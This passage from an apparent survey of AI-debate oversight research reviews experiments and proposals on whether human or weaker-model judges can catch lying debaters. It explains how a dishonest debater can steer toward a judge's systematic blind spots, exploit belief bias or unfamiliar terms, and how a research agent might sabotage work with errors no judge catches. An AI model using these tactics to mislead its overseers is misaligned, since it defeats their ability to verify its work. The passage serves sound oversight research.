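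The trees behind the PSPACE theorem are much deeper. The background service with 100 bits of state takes 100 halvings, so ρ^d is 2^100 when ρ = 2. If the depth grows as a fixed power of n, ρ^d is exponential for any fixed ρ above 1. With ρ = 1.1 and 1,000 levels, it is about 10^41.

To keep the overhead low, ρ would have to move closer to 1 as the tree gets deeper. At 100 levels, a ρ of 1.01 gives only 1.01^100, or about 2.7. But under a voting rule where Alice says that every part is true, a ρ of 1.01 means that 99 per cent of the sub-claims would have to be wrong before the conclusion failed, and the same would have to hold at every level of the tree. Li and colleagues suggest two other ways past the barrier. Bob might exploit the limits on Alice's own computing power, or a protocol might use something about human judgement beyond its answers. They consider it implausible that a protocol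 could do the latter in the way the proof of IP = PSPACE does, because that would mean reading the code by which a person judges.

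## Human judges in place of the ideal judge

The theory of debate assumes that the judge evaluates every leaf of the argument tree correctly. A human judge will sometimes make mistakes, and how much damage they do depends on whether the debaters can predict which leaves the judge will get wrong.

Suppose a tree has width 10 and depth 6, so it has a million leaves, and a human judge misjudges one leaf in 1,000. If these mistakes are random lapses, the judge gets about one debate in 1,000 wrong, whatever the debaters do, and a majority vote makes such errors much rarer. If the judge is instead consistently wrong about certain leaves, the tree contains about 1,000 leaves that the judge gets wrong on every reading, and adding voters with the same blind spots doesn't help.

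### Steering towards the judge's mistakes

Suppose Alice's claim is false, the debaters take turns choosing the next sub-claim, and Bob follows a plan that always leads to a false leaf. Alice makes three of the six choices, with ten options each, so she can reach 1,000 leaves. If the judge's fixed mistakes are scattered at random over the tree, the chance that the judge wrongly accepts at least one of these leaves is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 per cent. If the choices were random, the debate would reach a misjudged leaf only once in 1,000 times. Bob can sometimes avoid these leaves by attacking a different false sub-claim, if there is more than one.

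Deeper trees require far more accurate judges. In a tree with 20 levels, Alice makes ten choices and can reach ten billion leaves. Keeping her chance of finding a useful mistake at 1 per cent would require a judge who is wrong about only one leaf in a trillion.

Training rewards any argument the judge accepts, so Alice can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes without having a list of them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that this pressure concentrates a model's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

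The effect appears on a small scale in an experiment by Irving and colleagues, in which a small network, acting as judge, had to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge's errors were spread fairly widely over the digits. When a liar and an honest player took turns choosing the pixels, the successful lies were concentrated on 8s and 9s. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, probably because players could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so the honest player could not point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

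The table shows how much the judge's accuracy depended on whether the liar had to name a false digit in advance.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change the lie | Debate, liar names the lie first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The results in the last column are impressive because the liar could try all nine false digits and needed only one to work. But the game lasts at most six moves, and the judge's main handicap is that it cannot see the image. Irving and colleagues compared debate only with random pixels, so we don't know how the judge would have done with pixels chosen by a single player.

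### Belief, unfamiliar words and mixed evidence

People tend to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion, even if the argument is invalid. Psychologists call this belief bias. Irving and colleagues worry that a debater could open with a falsehood the judge already believes. The opponent's reply may then depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. A debate that follows a single line of argument gives the opponent little chance to establish them.

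Irving and colleagues reply that debate only needs judges above some threshold of ability, but nobody knows whether people are above it. If they are not, Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, or training them. Some psychological evidence supports this. In a 1997 study, cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted people's belief bias, and other research found that people score higher on science tests when the instructions focus on knowledge instead of belief. Choosing and training judges seems more promising than adding more of them, since most people share the bias. The debaters would also try to influence the judge's bias, which helps if a bias is easier to reduce than to strengthen and hurts otherwise.

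A judge may also have to rule on an argument whose concepts they don't understand. Suppose Alice defends a proof thousands of pages long, and Bob says the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1,729. Alice replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they narrow the dispute until they agree on three statements: the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, there is only one forgetful functor, and left adjoints are unique. Bob still denies that there is only one free functor. A judge who has never heard of functors can see that the three statements imply there is only one, and rules for Alice. Bob can't respond by attacking another lemma, because he has already said where the first mistake is.

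Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy. People may be bad at checking the logic of sentences full of words they don't know, and a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. They consider it an empirical question whether people can judge such arguments well enough. If people turn out to be too weak as judges, debates could end in honest admissions of ignorance, which are harmless, or in successful lies, which could be disastrous.

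Many judgements also combine several kinds of evidence, whereas a debate follows only one. Irving and colleagues suggest having one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. In a debate about a pull request, Alice might give each consideration a number of points for or against merging, and Bob would dispute one of those numbers. This works perfectly if the points add up, but often they don't. Ten passing tests provide much less than ten times the evidence of one if the same model wrote them all and misunderstood the task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* says that debate and similar protocols may fail because they have no good way to combine such correlated evidence.

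### Judges who have not read the text

Most experiments with realistic debates have tested a judge who lacks information. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. In each turn they could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations. The judge decided when to stop and received a small penalty for every extra round. The 19 participants, who included 12 members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges.

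Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge talks to a single expert who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. They also had GPT-4 play the experts. The table shows the judges' accuracy, with the number of sessions in brackets.

| Experts | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154) | 74% (96) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87) | 80% (76) |

The difference for human experts is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the difference for GPT-4 could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 also rarely misled judges as a consultant. They were right 87 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74 per cent when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants misled the judge 40 per cent of the time. Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that an opponent becomes more useful as experts become more persuasive, which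 is plausible but based on only two skill levels.

Even with debate, the judges were far from ideal. When they said they were at least 95 per cent confident, they were right only 88 per cent of the time. They were judging whole questions, and a good leaf should be easier to judge, but a tree with thousands of leaves would need a much lower error rate.

Michael and colleagues also examined the debates in which the judge was wrong, and often found more than one cause. In 38 per cent of them, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 25 per cent the judge stopped after a single round. More careful judges could avoid many of these mistakes. In 29 per cent, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge held, the kind of mistake that debaters trained to win would learn to exploit. In 46 per cent, the honest debater failed to use important evidence.

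This experiment supports the idea that rivals bring out the right evidence. It provides little evidence about large argument trees, because debates lasted only 2.7 rounds on average and anyone who read the story could usually have answered the question. It also didn't test belief bias, because the stories were fictional and in 91 per cent of the debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent.

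*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports better results with language models as debaters. The judges again had to answer comprehension questions without the text. Both people and models judged more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy or with no expert, and people did better than models under every protocol. Replacing most human judges with models to save time may therefore lose some accuracy at the leaves.

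These experiments leave open whether *training* models to win debates makes the judge more accurate, as predicted in the original proposal. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested this on reading comprehension with a model as the judge. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. They found no such improvement when they trained consultants to persuade the judge without an opponent. This is encouraging evidence about the incentives, but the debates were again about questions on a text and did not involve a deep argument tree.

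### Judges who see the problem but are less able

The PSPACE theorem concerns a judge who can read the whole question but lacks the computing power to answer it. An experiment closer to this setting would use a judge who has the same information as the debaters but is less capable than they are.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate, consultancy and direct answers by the judge. They used weaker models as stand-ins for human judges and varied the kind of advantage the stronger models had. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, cite this work as evidence that the gains from debate had not yet extended to tasks where the debaters have little or no extra information.

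People can also remain unreliable after reading a debate. In the test by Carro, Mester and colleagues, participants still chose the wrong statement about unfamiliar technologies 42 per cent of the time.

More recent results with models are better. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, 2026), a strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second copy criticises it, and a weaker model, which sees the whole problem, decides whether the solution is right. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added competition mathematics. The table shows how much more accurate the judge was with debate than with consultancy, in which only the proposer speaks.

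| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.9 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 10.8 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.6 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 2.5 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 1.5 (could be chance) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.3 (could be chance) |
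| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.6 (could be chance) |

According to Elasky, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objections. In the pairings that showed no gain, judges mostly summarised the two sides and checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken.

Even judges who benefited seem to have relied heavily on the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The questions that fooled the critic were probably harder, so this comparison exaggerates the critic's influence. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges accepting a better-informed critic's view without checking it, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves.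 A dishonest critic could exploit this. The critic and judge also came from the same model family and may share blind spots.

The critic in these experiments had no reason to be dishonest, because it could agree with the proposer. Julian Michael objected in the comments that this makes the setup a grader with extra help, not an adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that it is not adversarial and said they want to test both versions under training.

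Adding rebuttals to a solution and one critique made no measurable difference. A solution followed by a critique is a two-move game, whereas the PSPACE theorem needs the number of moves to grow with the size of the question. The rebuttals may have added nothing because one critique, such as an input on which the program fails, often settles a programming problem. These experiments therefore support debate for judges who are less able than the debaters, but only for shallow debates on questions with a definite answer.

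### An attempt to train a recursive protocol

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, to play prover-estimator debate, in which Alice splits a claim into sub-claims and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. The questions came from the same collection that Michael and colleagues used. Larger models judged the leaves, and the majority result of several checks counted as the truth.

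The training achieved almost nothing. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. Alice hardly changed from her starting model, and her average reward was near or below zero. Many of her sub-claims were barely relevant to the claims they were supposed to support. In a sample debate after training, Bob gave every sub-claim a probability near 50 per cent, even though he had access to the story.

Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory do not reliably lead to learning, and that the problem is structural, not just a lack of scale. The evidence for this is weak. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days, and the debates were kept shallow to save computing power. The judges at the leaves were noisy, so rewards were only weakly related to the truth. If a model can't yet split a claim into relevant parts, its behavior is little evidence of how it would respond to a good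 incentive to be honest. The experiment also included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it didn't test the protocol's main purpose.

Still, unlike most of the others, this experiment used a protocol that goes down a tree of claims. Buhl and colleagues noted in 2025 that most debate experiments had used the same collection of stories and simple protocols with little recursion. They list as open questions whether training reliably leads to good play and whether obfuscated arguments appear in practice as the theory predicts.

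### Letting Bob overrule the judge

If people cannot avoid all errors, a protocol might allow for them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from UK AISI, proposes a rule for doing this. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

Before the debate, Bob chooses a classifier, a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions as suspect. He may then replace the human answer to any marked question. If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors in the answers to any set of questions a classifier could mark.

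Alice claims that 66 of 99 studies support caffeine, and she needs 50 for a majority. Suppose these 99 are the only questions. If ε is 10 per cent, Bob can reverse nine answers, which leaves her with 57, so she still wins. If ε is 20 per cent, he can reverse 19, which leaves her with 47, so she loses. A claim that needs all 99 answers to be right fails if Bob can change even one. The rule therefore protects against systematic mistakes by giving up fragile arguments, much as the protocols for stable decompositions do.

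In practice there are far more than 99 possible questions, and the fraction ε depends on which questions we count. Even if people are wrong about only one in 1,000 of the questions they normally encounter, trained debaters could end most of their debates on strange questions that people rarely encounter, and people might get all of these wrong. The judge would then be wrong most of the time even though the assumption about ordinary questions was true. Researchers can observe which questions trained debaters produce, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of those correctly.

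Bob's classifier is also too large to write down, because it has to cover every possible question. The post suggests using a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, to represent it. Anyone can ask Cliff whether to reject a particular answer, and he returns to the same state after every question, so earlier questions don't affect his choices. The judge tests him on a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject too many answers. But Cliff has to be ready for every question in advance, which may be very hard.

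A reader asked how anyone could set ε for questions with no known right answers. One reply was to have large expert teams spend much more time on a sample of questions and compare their answers with the usual ones. This would find the mistakes that extra effort corrects, but not those that the experts share. Another reply was to increase ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, and then reduce it slightly. This finds roughly the largest ε at which the system is still useful, but doesn't measure how often people are wrong.

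The reader also pointed out that if Bob chooses the classifier after seeing the main question, he can mark every question relevant to it. For a narrow main question, these may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions, but marking them would leave Alice with no usable human answers. This objection is serious for a rule that measures errors over a broad range of questions, because most debates concern only a small part of that range.

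### A safety case that allows for some wrong verdicts

Buhl and colleagues instead ask whether a system could be safe even if its judges are sometimes wrong. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. Debate is supposed to keep the fraction of wrong outputs small.

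Buhl and colleagues worry only about the judges' systematic errors, so the safety case needs evidence that people make few of these and that the model imitating them does not add many of its own. Researchers could test human judges on mathematics, where they can check the verdicts, but the results may not carry over to questions without clear answers. The model could also deliberately misrepresent human judgement to help the system being trained. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

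A judge who sees only the leaves can also miss equivocation, because a word may change meaning between two sub-claims that are each true. Prover-estimator debate does not prevent this, although cross-examination might.

Because some errors will remain, Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent makes them exactly where the judges cannot catch them and does as much harm as possible. They therefore restrict the agent to work in which serious harm would take many bad actions. The agent runs in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing one or two weeks' worth of human research. It then sends back a paper, and the developers reset the data centre. Training continues during deployment, so the agent still faces debates about its actions.

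The developers use the paper only if it passes several separate debates. This works well against random mistakes, but a paper with an error that every judge would miss passes all the debates as easily as one. Buhl and colleagues would need to show that the agent cannot produce such a paper, and they say current techniques do not yet support a strong safety case of this kind.
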